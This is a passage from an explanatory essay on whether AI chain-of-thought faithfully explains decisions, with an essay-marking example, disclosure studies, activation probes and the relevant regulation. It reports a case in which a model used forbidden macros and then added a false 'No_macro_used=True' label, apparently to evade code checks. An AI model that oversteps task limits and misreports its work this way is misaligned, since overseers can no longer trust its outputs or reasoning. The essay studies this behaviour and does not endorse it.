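*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) challenges the way researchers interpret these experiments. Based on tests of three fairly small models, it argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that searching for certain words can mislead. Any readable account of a large network has to omit most of what happened in it. For example, the professor's opinion may have made the model consider option C more carefully, and the reasoning may then correctly report the arguments that decided the answer.

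This is a good objection to treating every omission as a falsehood, but it is weaker when the omitted fact decided the result. The student's mark would have been 14 without the teacher's note, and an explanation that omits the note gives her no way to discover this, even if the model also used the quotations.

Researchers can avoid part of the dispute by asking the model directly whether it used a piece of information. In October 2026, *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tested eleven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol, and one large open model. Each prompt contained a question and some outside information. It also instructed the model to end by stating whether it had used that information, so a failure to disclose it cannot be excused on the ground that nobody asked.

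For eight models, the researchers also placed either an answer key or a neutral note in the standing instructions given before the user's question. The neutral note is a useful control because, without it, a model that always claimed to have used everything it received would appear perfectly candid. One weakness is that Gemini 3.8 Flash judged all the replies, including its own. The paper also reports that a method called counterfactual training makes models better at identifying what they used, so developers may be able to improve faithfulness as well as measure it.

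### Looking inside the model

Researchers also study a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes text. They look for patterns in these numbers that correspond to particular concepts. This approach does not depend on what the model writes.

To build a "probe", for example, they would collect essays for which a teacher's note changed the mark and essays for which it did not, record the model's activations in each case, and train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier also worked on new essays, they could use it to flag marks that probably depended on a note, even when the model's reasoning mentioned only quotations. To confirm that the pattern affected the mark, they would have to alter those activations and see whether the mark changed, because the probe might have learned something that merely accompanies the notes,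 such as longer files.

A case from 2026 shows how internal evidence can contradict a model's written reasoning. Anthropic published its assessment of the model Claude Mythos Preview in a *System Card* dated 7 April 2026. In a newsletter article on the *System Card*, akulakov describes a task in which the model used macros (small programs inside a document) although the task ruled them out. The model then added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script, where it had no function. Anthropic has a tool that translates the model's activations into words, and at that moment the tool's output included the phrase "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics", but the model's chain of thought contained nothing similar.

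The translation is also generated text and could be wrong, so it should not count as proof by itself. The useless line supports it, because it is hard to think of an innocent reason for adding one. But this evidence concerns a single episode, and it explains only the false label, not the earlier decision to use macros. It also does not show how often the model's reasoning leaves out such things, which the hint experiments measure.

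Outsiders can rarely repeat this kind of analysis. The college can examine the internals of an open-weight model if it has the expertise, but for a commercial model it depends on the developer or on an evaluator with special access. The college can delete a note and run an essay again with either kind of model.

### What a fluent but false account would satisfy

The sentence about quotations is not faithful, but it does well on the other two tests of an explanation. The student can understand it easily, yet she still does not understand how the college marked her essay. A prediction task like DARPA's would show this.

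The comment can also help her write a better essay next time, because she can count the quotations and see that the criticism is fair. It is no use for an appeal, because it directs her to the essay when the fault is in the file. A college could reasonably provide such comments to help students write, provided it called them feedback and did not present them as the reasons for the mark.

If the college does present them as reasons, it can still satisfy several official texts. It can answer on the EU expert group's assessment list that it explained the decision, and it can describe the model as "explained" under MEASURE 2.9. The model's maker satisfies Article 53 whether or not the sentence is true, because the article does not require explanations of outputs. Signatories of the code of practice are supposed to treat unfaithful reasoning as a possible safety problem, but a false comment on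 an essay would not by itself put them in breach.

The sentence would fail NIST's principle of explanation accuracy. Like the lender's false letter, it would also be unlawful under the GDPR if the model alone decided the mark and the decision significantly affected the student. Under the GDPR, a system's complexity does not excuse a failure to explain its decisions, so the college could not defend itself by saying that it had passed on the model's explanation in good faith. The college would do better to test the model and write the explanation itself: "A teacher's note in your file affected your mark. Without it, the system gives your essay 14."
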